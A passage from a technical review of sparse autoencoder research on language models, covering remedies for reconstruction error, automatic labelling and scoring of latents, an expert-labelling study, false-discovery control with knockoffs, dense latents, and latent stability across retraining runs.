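They ran this on GPT-2 small, an early, very small language model, with about 2 million tokens. At layer 6, the new baseline did nearly as much damage as the SAE errors, for SAEs with various numbers of active latents. At other layers, it generally matched the SAE errors more closely than evenly spread noise did, but the match varied a lot. Engels and colleagues summarise this follow-up work as showing that the effect disappears, but it would be more accurate to say that it mostly disappears in one small model.

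The result explains the errors' effects, but the errors are still harmful. If a reconstruction error is about as damaging as a typical difference between activations, the SAE hasn't selectively preserved the information the model uses. End-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions, can do better. Their reconstruction errors are often large but have small effects on the output. When Lee and Heimersheim gradually lengthened these errors, the model's predictions changed little until the errors were about 60 percent as long as the average distance between two activations. But contrary to the researchers' expectations, individual latents from end-to-end SAEs influenced the output no more than those from ordinary SAEs, and sometimes less.

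Zaher and colleagues still cite the original version of the claim in the introduction to their 2026 study, and Claflin's test also uses evenly spread noise.

### What a smaller error would be worth

A proof by Delisle and Tan is worth having in mind before comparing remedies. Suppose that all activations lie along a single direction **v**, and a dictionary contains two latents:

**d₁** = cos *θ* **v** + sin *θ* **u**  and  **d₂** = cos *θ* **v** − sin *θ* **u**

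Here **u** is any direction at right angles to **v**. When both latents are equally active, the **u** parts cancel and the sum lies along **v**. A matching pair of latents handles activations that point the opposite way. This works for every angle *θ* between 0 and 90 degrees, so infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly. When *θ* is close to 90 degrees, the latents hardly resemble **v**. Delisle and Tan show that two such dictionaries can both have zero error even though every active latent in one is nearly at right angles to every active latent in the other.

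We could not tell from zero error that the data contain one direction, or which direction it is. A remedy that only reduces the residual may still be useful, because it leaves less of the activation outside the components.

### More latents, or more of them at once

Widening the dictionary helps predictions as well as reconstructions. When Gao and colleagues changed only the dictionary's size and kept the number of active latents fixed, the damage to the model's predictions fell smoothly with the reconstruction error.

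The difficulty is the amount of computation required. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as *n*^0.65. If the computation per token is proportional to *n*, the total grows as *n*^1.65. Halving the shrinking term would then take about 180 times as much computation at *k* = 128 and more than a thousand times as much at *k* = 32, and the constant would stay the same in both cases. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error. OpenAI said in *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts may require billions or trillions of features.

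Many latents in a large dictionary can also end up dead, meaning that they no longer activate. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents, only 12 million of which were still active at the end of training. O'Neill and colleagues note that the same SAE had latents for only about 60 percent of the London boroughs, although the language model it was trained on could list them all. Better training methods can largely prevent dead latents. Gao and colleagues reduced them to 7 percent in their largest SAE.

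Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe how an SAE can waste width even when every latent is alive. Some features vary continuously, such as a position on a circle. An SAE can keep reducing its error by covering the circle with more latents, each for a shorter arc. If this reduces the error more than learning a new, rarer feature would, training will favour it.

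They model this trade-off by assuming that the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+*α*), and that the loss on a feature with *m* latents falls as *m*^−*β*. When *β* is larger than *α*, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents *N*. When *β* is smaller than *α*, it grows only as *N*^((1+*β*)/(1+*α*)), so the number of features found per latent tends to zero. In one simulation, a single continuous feature, the most common one, took up nearly all the latents. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, though the error still fell as a power law in the number of latents.

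Nobody knows whether real SAEs behave like this, because the true frequencies and shapes of a language model's features are unknown. There is some reason for optimism, though, because when Michaud and colleagues let their artificial features vary in strength as well as position, as real features may well do, the SAEs soon stopped adding latents.

Raising *k*, the number of active latents, is a less resource-intensive way to reduce the error. In Bangachev and colleagues' experiments on the image model DINOv2-Large, the residual with 8,192 latents and *k* = 32 was 0.395. Doubling the number of latents reduced it to 0.358, and doubling *k* instead reduced it to 0.360. However, each activation then has more components to interpret. Gao and colleagues found that simple text patterns explained latents less well as *k* increased, although SAEs with a larger *k* did better on some other tests, including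 how few output tokens each latent affects.

### Better encoding, and help from earlier layers

A slower search might pick better latents from the same dictionary than the encoder does. Engels and colleagues tested this with gradient pursuit, which builds up a combination of latents step by step, using the same number of active latents as the encoder. This reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5 percent but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

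This result is hard to reconcile with their hypothesis that the nonlinear part consists mostly of errors the SAE introduces, since a better choice of latents should then have removed much of it. The researchers suggest that the search fixed easy linear mistakes, such as shrinkage. Alternatively, the introduced errors may come from dictionary latents that point in slightly wrong directions, in which case no method of choosing among them would help much. Or the search may share the encoder's weaknesses. The experiment does rule out the possibility that a modestly better encoder would eliminate the nonlinear error.

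Earlier parts of the model supply some of the missing information. The activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B is the sum of the previous layer's activation and the outputs of two processing blocks, and each has its own published SAE. Engels and colleagues used the reconstructions from those SAEs to predict the layer-20 residual. Each reconstruction explained 6 to 10 percent of the total residual and 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear part.

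The layer-20 SAE's own reconstruction predicted much more, about 50 percent of the nonlinear part, but this is partly circular. The nonlinear part is defined as the activation minus the reconstruction minus the linear prediction, so the reconstruction is one of its ingredients. The figures for earlier layers don't have this problem, and they are modest. Using them also means running several dictionaries to account for one activation. (ReSAE, described in the previous section, brings earlier layers into the training itself.)

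### A second dictionary for the residual

Evidence is limited and contradictory on whether training another SAE on the residual can recover any features that the first dictionary lacks.

Claflin trained a second SAE on the residual at a middle layer of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, as a control for a different method, and reports no significant improvement in reconstruction. But Engels and colleagues trained one SAE on the linear part of the residual and another on the nonlinear part, and these explained 46 percent and 41 percent of their respective parts. Since the parts were about equal in size, the two SAEs together would have removed a little over 40 percent of the residual, assuming their own errors don't overlap much.

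The models and settings differ, and Engels and colleagues trained their extra SAEs to study the residual rather than to repair the reconstruction. Their setup also needs a dense linear map to separate the two parts before the new SAEs run. A fair test would compare a pair of dictionaries with one large dictionary that has the same total number of latents and the same number active. Without that comparison, any gain might come from using more latents. Even if a second dictionary worked, it would add more latents to label, and on the evidence above, those from the nonlinear part would be slightly harder to explain.

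### Dictionaries for one subject

O'Neill and colleagues instead reduced what the dictionary has to cover. They trained the medical SAEs described in the previous section on about 195,000 examples, or 50 million tokens, and these SAEs explained more variance than general-purpose ones. They found latents for medical concepts, including infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the inner ear. When they ran a general SAE on the same text, the active latents they highlight included ones for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

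O'Neill and colleagues then applied Engels and colleagues' tests to the residual. A linear map could predict less of the residual for the medical SAEs than for the general ones, which suggests that the medical SAEs had picked up linear structure that the general ones missed. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the residual is smaller and "more purely nonlinear". But they also report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs, which they define as a share of the variance of the *activation*, not of the residual. Taken literally, this means that specialised training reduced linear error but increased nonlinear error. That would fit badly with the idea that the nonlinear part is a fixed floor.

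Some of the gain may also come from the format of the text rather than its medical content. The researchers put all the examples into a uniform question-and-answer format, partly so that the SAE wouldn't have to use many latents to represent the structure of the text. A dictionary trained on that format has an advantage over a general one on text in the same format, whatever the subject. A test on ordinary medical prose, such as case notes, would help to separate the effect of the format from that of the subject. The approach also works only for people who know in advance which subject they care about, because a medical dictionary will presumably do worse on everything else.

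### An added linear path

A linear map can predict much of the residual, so one could build such a map into the dictionary. The map would need some restriction, because an SAE's target is its own input and an unrestricted linear path would copy the activation straight to the output, giving zero error and explaining nothing. (A transcoder's target differs from its input, so a direct path, or skip connection, does not make the problem trivial.) Engels and colleagues suggest a "low-rank" side channel, which would carry only a limited number of directions past the sparse latents. This fits their conjecture that some subspaces hold features that are active nearly all the time, which a sparse dictionary handles badly.

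A side channel would turn part of the residual into unexplained components. The reconstruction would improve, but someone would still have to interpret the dense directions.

Claflin's method adds two paths that start from the latents instead of the activation. One is linear, and the other multiplies pairs of latents to capture cases where two concepts combine into something new. Claflin's example is that "surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety. When Claflin added these paths to an already trained SAE with 50,000 latents, the error fell by 23 percent. When Claflin trained the SAE and the paths together, the error was 41 percent lower than an ordinary SAE's, and the divergence in the model's predictions fell by about half.

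These are the largest gains of any remedy here, but their cause is unclear. In the version with a finished SAE, the linear path accounted for 95.5 percent of the correction. But an SAE's decoder is already linear in the latents. If the decoder computes *Wh* and the new path computes *Uh* from the same latents, their sum is (*W* + *U*)*h*, which a single decoder could compute. The gain would have to come from further training, or from latents that the path could use and the SAE could not.

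Claflin describes an SAE trained with 1,024 active latents that had an error of 0.136. When restricted to the 250 most active latents, it had an error of 0.367, which the added paths reduced by 23 percent to 0.281. If all three figures are on the same scale, the repaired reconstruction still had about twice the error of the unrestricted SAE. The pairwise path is the more novel idea, because no decoder can imitate it, and it contributed 4.5 percent of the correction.

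### Adapting the model to the dictionary

Another option is to leave the residual alone and make the model less sensitive to it. In the master's thesis *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels (2025) froze the SAE and fine-tuned the language model around it so that its predictions when running on reconstructions would match those of the original model. This removed 30 to 55 percent of the extra loss caused by inserting the SAE.

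After fine-tuning, the dictionary describes a different model. This may be acceptable if people will use the fine-tuned model, since its later layers run only on the reconstruction. If the aim is to understand the original model, the lower loss is misleading. The original still computes with the full activation, including the part that the SAE leaves out, and fine-tuning may have changed how the later layers arrive at the same outputs.

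## How many components lack a good explanation?

Shrinking the residual moves more of the activation into the components, which still need explanations. In 2026, three researchers examined a dictionary for Gemma-2-9B and found good explanations for 45 to 51 percent of its latents. When people judged latents from dictionaries for a much smaller model, only about one in seven looked meaningless. The studies also differed in the examples people saw and the standard they applied, and these choices can change the result a great deal.

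### Writing the label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source pipeline for automatic labelling, whose tests several later studies use. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent fires.
2. For each latent, pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active, highlight the tokens it fires on and list how strongly it fires.
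3. Give these to a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) and ask for a short description of the pattern.

Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $200 for a million latents.

Some latents never reach this stage. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15 percent per layer didn't fire on any of the 10 million tokens. Most of these weren't dead, because only 5 percent didn't fire when the researchers used 1,024-token passages, the length used in training.

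The choice of examples also affects the label. Labels based only on the strongest activations tend to be precise but miss what the latent does when it activates more weakly, while labels based on the full range of strengths can be too vague to be useful. Examples of 32 tokens may also be too short to show that a latent is responding to something much earlier in the text.

Other latents are easier to describe by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the inputs that activate it have no simple description. A pipeline that uses only inputs will tend to record such a latent as badly explained.

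### Scoring the label

The next step is to test whether the label predicts where the latent fires. The usual tests are:

| Test | What the scorer receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | the label and a passage | predict how strongly the latent fires on each token |
| Detection | the label and a mix of passages | pick the passages in which the latent fires |
| Fuzzing | the label and passages with some tokens marked | decide whether the marks are on the right tokens |
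| Intruder | no label, four passages that activate the latent and one that doesn't | find the odd one out |

The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. For detection and fuzzing, guessing gives a score of about 0.5.

A low score on the first three tests can result from a bad label or from a latent that has no good explanation. The intruder test avoids this ambiguity because it doesn't use a label. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, took the test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They averaged 65 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They scored over 80 percent on a third of the latents and below 30 percent on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores were usually somewhat lower but correlated strongly with theirs (0.85).

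The one-in-seven figure may be slightly too low. Paulo and Belrose saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages for a typical latent. Someone guessing at random would score 30 percent or more about a third of the time with 10 sets and about a fifth of the time with 20, so a few meaningless latents could have passed. More importantly, a latent can pass this test without having a good label, because people may spot the odd passage without being able to put the pattern into words. Paulo and Belrose count such a latent as interpretable.

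They also ran a version in which all five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different band of activation strength. When that passage was a weak activation and the other four were among the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51 percent of the time. If latents meant the same thing at every strength, it should have done so only about 20 percent of the time, by guessing. A label that fits a latent's strongest activations may therefore not fit its weak ones.

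### Specificity and sensitivity

In its July 2024 notes, Anthropic distinguishes two ways a label can be right. *Specificity* is the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. (Statisticians call this precision and use "specificity" for something else.) *Sensitivity* is the probability that the latent fires when the concept is present.

A label can score well on detection and still have very low sensitivity, because the test contains a far higher share of activating passages than ordinary text does. As an invented example, suppose a latent fires in 1 passage in 10,000, and its label fits 95 percent of the passages in which it fires and 5 percent of the others. In a test with equal numbers of both, a scorer who applies the label perfectly gets 95 percent right. But in 10,000 ordinary passages, the label fits about 501, and the latent fires in only about one of those, so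 the label's sensitivity is about 0.2 percent even though its specificity is 95 percent.

The latents Anthropic showcased didn't fire in most of the text about their concepts. They still ranked in the top 0.1 to 10 percent of the dictionary for how much of that text they fired in, but the latents that ranked higher often had labels that fit the concept less closely. The latent that fired in the most neuroscience snippets seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people, which aren't always about the brain. The one clear success was a latent for the history of tourist attractions, which fired in every snippet that scored 9 or 10 for relevance to tourist destinations.

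The researchers suggest that several latents may share a concept. For example, they found a latent that fires near the word "brain", often where the brain-sciences latent does not. If latents do share a concept, the dictionary may cover it better than any one latent does, and the labels of the individual latents are too broad. The researchers could not account for all the clear instances in this way, though.

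Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents without using their labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a latent, had it write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. They examined 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, from a million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. The failures seem to be real, because people who didn't know where the passages came from judged 79 percent of those that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of those that did activate it.

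The models and dictionaries differ, but the contrast suggests that broad labels explain much of Anthropic's finding that latents did not fire on text matching their labels. A latent that does not fire on most neuroscience text may still fire reliably on one particular kind.

However, Tian and colleagues tested mostly easy cases. They kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled, dropping those that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens and those that often stopped firing when a passage was cut to about 20 tokens. Among latents that passed such filters, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in SAEs with a million. Latents in wider SAEs seem to miss more of the text they should fire on.

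### How far to trust the scores

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same latents repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents. This figure is 1 if the scores are perfectly repeatable and about 0 if they are all noise. When only the random draw of example passages changed, it was between −0.08 and 0.35 for all four kinds of score they tried, on both of the models they tested. For three of the four, the ten best latents in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another.

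Averages were steadier: on the small model Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different collections of text. A dictionary's average score may therefore be fairly repeatable even though its list of badly explained latents would change with the next random draw. Repeatability can also be low because the latents hardly differ in quality, in which case their order would matter less. Detection was the most stable test overall, while fuzzing scores changed a great deal even when the researchers only reworded the explanation.

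A high score can also come from something other than the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes latents and their labels. The software that built the tests puts more marks on the wrong examples than on the right ones, an average of 3.6 against 1.9 for latents from GPT-2 small. A rule that only counts marks, and is given the number on the wrong examples, scores 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. A version of the rule that works out this number from the test itself scored 0.902 on new latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

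The language models seem to have relied little, if at all, on this clue. When Chen removed it and reran one of them, its score changed by only 0.001. Still, a score of 0.84 on such a test doesn't by itself show that an explanation is good, since a method that never reads the explanation can score higher.

A useful check is to give the scorer a different latent's explanation. Chen did this on newly collected text, using Jev, a commercial model, as the scorer. Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the latents' real activity when it had the right explanations and 0.013 when it had the wrong ones, so the explanations clearly contain information. But a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to only about 11 percent of the variance in activity, and the rest is a mixture of what the explanations miss and Jev's mistakes.

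The number of components that lack a good explanation also depends on the score a study requires for an explanation to count as good. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that roughly 30 percent of latents had interpretability scores above 0.7 even when the encoder was frozen at random values.

### Three experts and 16,384 latents

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) present an interactive system that brings human judgment back into the process. They tried it on an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. For each latent, the system has 20 activating passages from four bands of activation strength, explanations by three language models, and three scores for each explanation. Three researchers with one to three years of interpretability experience each spent about two hours sorting the latents.

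There are five categories, and they separate faults in the dictionary from faults in the explanation:

| Category | Source of the fault | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | none | the explanations match the passages | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Noisy activation | dictionary | the passages have no coherent pattern | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Incoherent splitting | dictionary | two latents divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
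| Missed syntax | explainer | the explanations omit a surface pattern, such as a prefix | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Missed context | explainer | the explanations omit a topic, domain or tone | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

Incoherent splitting is hard to see in a single latent. One latent fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. Both explanations seemed accurate until an expert compared them.

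On these figures, better explanations could fix only 5 to 9 percent of the latents. Nearly all the other failures come from noisy activations, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to retrain the SAE rather than improve the explainer.

However, there are good reasons not to take "about half" as a measurement. The experts gave a final category by hand to only 88, 85 and 106 latents. A classifier trained on their judgments labelled the rest, more than 99 percent of the dictionary. The system also fails latents whose average score is below a cut-off before anyone sees them, though an expert can reverse this later. Kim and colleagues chose the default cut-off partly to make the passing and failing groups roughly equal. The experts could adjust it, but a result near 50 percent is less informative if the system starts from a roughly even split.

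The hand labels are rather different. Excluding latents in the splitting category, the experts judged 58 to 66 percent well explained and 26 to 29 percent noisy. These percentages aren't estimates for the whole dictionary either, because the system selects typical and then ambiguous cases for people to review, not a random sample.

To check the labels, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 latents that at least one expert had categorised by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 and one author labelled these latents separately, without seeing the experts' labels, and the author then decided the final answers after reading Claude's reasons. A score called macro-F1 measures how well the labels match this set. For each of the five categories, it combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true members that received the label, and it then averages the five results,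 with 1 being a perfect score.

The experts' hand labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's labels scored 0.23 to 0.29. The classifier's low scores are a serious weakness because almost all the percentages in the table come from it. The classifier may do better on ordinary latents, because the reference set contains many difficult ones. One of the experts suggested showing a random sample of the automatic labels for checking, which would have helped to show whether it does.

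The experts also disagreed with one another. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.48 to 0.66, apparently based on the 33 latents that more than one of them labelled by hand. They differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a latent well explained rather than noisy, and that judgement determines the headline figure.

Whether a latent has a good explanation can be a close call. One expert first rejected the explanation suggested for latent 10361, "missing", after finding few matches in the passages. On a closer look, the expert saw that the passages did express the idea, in phrases such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to well explained. Kim and colleagues attribute the change to anchoring, because this expert read the explanations before the passages.

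Latents that affect the output but have no clear input pattern, like the one for reputation, could also be classified as noisy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these latents, and latents with several unrelated meanings, may need their own categories.

A rule that applied the system's default thresholds to automatic scores, with no human judgment, caught only 10 percent of the noisy latents in the reference set and passed 58 percent of them as well explained. The experts, with the classifier's labels included, caught 67 to 87 percent of the noisy latents but recognised only 55 to 75 percent of the well-explained ones, against the rule's 84 percent. Overall, each expert did only slightly better than the rule, with a macro-F1 of 0.37 to 0.41 against 0.36. Combining all three experts raised macro-F1 to 0.62, mostly because hand labels replaced the classifier's.

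So using the scores tends to count too many latents as explained, while these experts tended to label too many as noise. The 10 and 58 percent figures come from a set of mostly difficult cases, so the rule may perform better on the whole dictionary.

### Counts from 2023

Earlier studies don't provide a comparable percentage. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 XL and scored them by simulation. For a sample of 400 of these neurons, Chen reports a mean correlation of 0.160 between the simulated and real activity, which corresponds to less than 3 percent of the variance. For each neuron, OpenAI's files list the five texts that activate it most strongly before any others. A rule that predicts activity only in those five texts scores 0.227 without any explanation, although GPT-4 did not see this order. Part of the shortfall came from GPT-4's predictions, since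 Jev reached 0.197 with the same explanations. The explanations were still poor on average, but we can't tell from an average how many neurons had good ones.

In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues) reported using an SAE to extract "a large number of interpretable features" from a one-layer language model. According to its abstract, the SAE decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents. This figure counts every latent, whether or not it has a good explanation, so it can't be compared with DECODE's 45 to 51 percent to tell whether the share of well-explained components has risen.

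### Putting an error rate on a list of latents

Anyone who tests thousands of latents will find some that pass by luck. If none of DECODE's 16,384 latents had some property, and a researcher tested each of them for it at the usual 5 percent significance level, about 820 would still pass. In a real case, *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives 61 of 141 latents as passing an intruder test at that level, of which luck could explain about seven. (The paper's main results use a stricter bar.)

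Statisticians deal with this by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the items that pass. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied one such method, called knockoffs, to an SAE for the small language model Pythia-70M. The question was which latents carry information about whether a film review is positive or negative. The steps were:

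1. Run 4,096 labelled sentences from reviews through the model, and keep the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 latents.
2. Generate a knockoff of each latent, a random imitation that has the same correlations with the other latents. The procedure ignores the sentiment labels, so a knockoff can't tell a classifier anything about sentiment that the real latents don't.
3. Train a classifier to predict sentiment from the latents and knockoffs together.
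4. For each latent, calculate *W* = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|.
5. Keep the latents whose *W* is at least some threshold *t*.

A latent that adds nothing about sentiment is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents that lose by a wide margin therefore gives an estimate of how many won by a wide margin through luck. For a target rate of 10 percent, the method takes the smallest *t* for which

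*(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1*

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed, which is 25 percent of those tested and 0.4 percent of the dictionary. With 129 as the denominator, the formula implies that at most 11 latents lost to their knockoffs by 0.158 or more.

A latent that survives probably carries some information about sentiment in film reviews that the other 511 don't. It may still lack a good explanation, because the test doesn't evaluate explanations. The model also may not use the latent, and finding out would require changing the latent and observing the output.

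Failing the test means even less than passing it. A good latent for the past tense would probably fail a test about sentiment, yet Enkhbayar concludes that the 75 percent of latents that failed "represent noise or spurious correlations". Enkhbayar also describes the latents that lost most heavily to their knockoffs as actively misleading, but some heavy losses are expected by chance, and the method uses them to estimate the error rate.

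The 10 percent guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. It applies to the average over repeated experiments, so more than 10 percent of this particular list could be wrong. It also depends on the knockoffs imitating the latents' joint distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, whereas a latent's activity is never negative and is often exactly zero. Because the knockoffs are random, another draw could produce a different list, but the study used only one seed.

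Applying the method to explanations would require text marked for the concept in each label, which is a lot of work for thousands of latents. Judging a random sample is a simpler way to estimate the share of a dictionary's latents that have good explanations. In an invented example, if an expert judged 400 randomly chosen latents and found 200 well explained, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 45 to 55 percent. Judging 400 latents would take five to seven hours at the pace of DECODE's experts. The interval would cover only sampling error, so a stricter expert could still get a quite different number.

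## Are unexplained components noise or unrecognised structure?

The experts who used DECODE put nearly half of a dictionary's latents down as noisy. That describes the passages the experts saw, and a latent can have incoherent passages for at least three reasons:

- It is an *artefact*. Training produced the latent because it lowers the error a little, and nothing in the network corresponds to it.
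- It reflects *unrecognised computation*. The network does represent this thing, but nobody has worked out what it is, perhaps because it doesn't show in a short passage.
- It is a *mixture* of several real features, each of which would be easy to label by itself.

The three hypotheses make different predictions:

| Test | Artefact | Unrecognised computation | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the dictionary from another random start | the latent doesn't return | the latent returns | the same features return in a different mixture |
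| Switch the latent off in the model | little effect | a specific, repeatable effect | different effects on different inputs |
| Train a dictionary on an untrained network | similar latents appear | they don't appear | they don't appear |

These predictions are rough. A systematic fault in the method would recur in every run, and a real feature may be so rare that switching it off hardly changes any average. A latent can also be partly noise and partly real structure.

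### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

Most SAE latents are off on nearly every token, but some fire on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. These *dense* latents are hard to label from examples because they fire in passages on all sorts of topics. Some researchers have treated them as a fault and added penalties to training to get rid of them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training creates dense latents by accident. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense latents. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents after the dense subspace was removed, but not in the control, at dictionary sizes of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't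 reduce the number of dense latents.

So dense latents come from a particular part of the activations. This doesn't yet show that the model uses that part, since an SAE would presumably also form dense latents for a large, useless signal that is always present. Better evidence comes from working out what individual latents track. Sun and colleagues found six classes, mostly in published SAEs for the same model:

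| Class | What the latents track | Where they are common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text | early layers for sentences and paragraphs, all layers for the whole text |
| Context-binding | whichever idea is current in this particular text | middle layers |
| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the next token | last layers |
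| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | last layer |
| Meaningful-word | whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | early layers |
| PCA | the direction along which activations vary most | not tied to one range of layers |

The position latents follow simple patterns that can be hard to see in a list of top passages. A latent that tracks distance from the last full stop does so whatever the topic, so its top passages look unrelated. Sun and colleagues found these latents by correlating activity along each latent's direction with distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text, over 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens.

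The nullspace latents have no recognisable input pattern, and the tokens they promote are mostly meaningless. Only 0.4 percent of the latents at layer 25 lie substantially along nullspace directions, but they make up 40 percent of the dense ones. When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one of them, latent 14325, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities changed far more than when they removed a randomly chosen latent. The effect shrank substantially when they held the model's rescaling of the activation fixed. This suggests that the model adjusts its confidence by lengthening the activation in a direction that has little other effect, so that the rescaling shrinks the rest of the activation. A component that would fail any ordinary labelling test can therefore still have a specific function. However, other nullspace latents had negligible effects on confidence, and their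 function is unknown.

Context-binding latents are harder to label. The two latents in one layer 12 pair tracked "casino facts" and "looking for a buyer" in one text, and "healthcare" and "press conference" in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one latent or the other while it continued a text, and a language model judged which latent's example passages the continuation resembled. For this pair, the judge rated 4.3 percent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text and 71.1 percent when they came from other texts. If the latents take on a new meaning in each text, no fixed label can be right. But Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the pair has a general meaning that nobody has recognised.

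Many dense latents also come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activity can't go below zero, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be above or below its usual level. The quantity may well be real, but the method splits it into two components, and someone labelling either latent sees only half of its range.

The study's title is a bit too strong. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the others are mixtures of sparse features. The PCA class is also hardly an explanation, since it gives a latent's direction but not its meaning. Layer 25 has only about a hundred dense latents, of which the 21 alphabet latents make up a fifth. Most of the latents that DECODE's experts called noisy must therefore fire much more rarely, and they could be of a quite different kind.

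### Training the dictionary again

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested whether latents of all kinds return when an SAE is retrained. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. All the SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting values. A latent counted as returning in another SAE if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent there. About 52 percent of latents were *stable*, returning in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent were *unstable*, returning in at most 5 percent.

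Automatic explanations fit the stable latents better. Gerasimov and colleagues report 4.5 times as many perfect detection scores among stable latents, but the stable group is about five times as large, so the ratio is evidence of a better fit only if they scored equal numbers from each group. The word "substring" appears in 38.9 percent of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3 percent for stable ones, whereas "phrase" appears in 4.1 percent and 32.0 percent. GPT-5 identified a latent's group from its explanation alone 88 percent of the time. So unstable latents often get an explanation, but it tends to be about spelling or punctuation.

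Unstable latents are also less important on average. The researchers deleted groups of latents from the reconstruction, removing four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are less active. Deleting the unstable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than deleting the stable ones.

All this fits the artefact hypothesis, but the geometry suggests that the unstable latents are mixtures of real features. They span fewer dimensions than the stable latents, and they span approximately the same subspace from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this could happen using artificial 32-dimensional data, in which 80 features had their own directions and another 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25 percent of the time, because a limited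 number of directions can cover a plane in many ways, and each run settled on a different one. Someone inspecting one of those latents would see a blend of real features that another run would blend differently.

The evidence that this happens in GPT-2 is weaker than the phrase "low-dimensional" suggests. By the study's measure, the unstable latents occupy the equivalent of 59 to 65 percent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for the stable ones. If they filled 60 percent of the dimensions evenly, a random direction would on average have 60 percent of its squared length inside their subspace, so overlap between runs is weak evidence unless it exceeds that level. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the mechanism may not account for every unstable latent.

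Part of the instability clearly comes from the choice of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% |

In TopK models, allowing more active latents reduced the residual but more than doubled the share of latents that were unstable, meaning that they depended on the random start. JumpReLU explained the same variance with a third as many unstable latents, although it had a few more latents active at a time. More training reduced the unstable share, but in the main setting it levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

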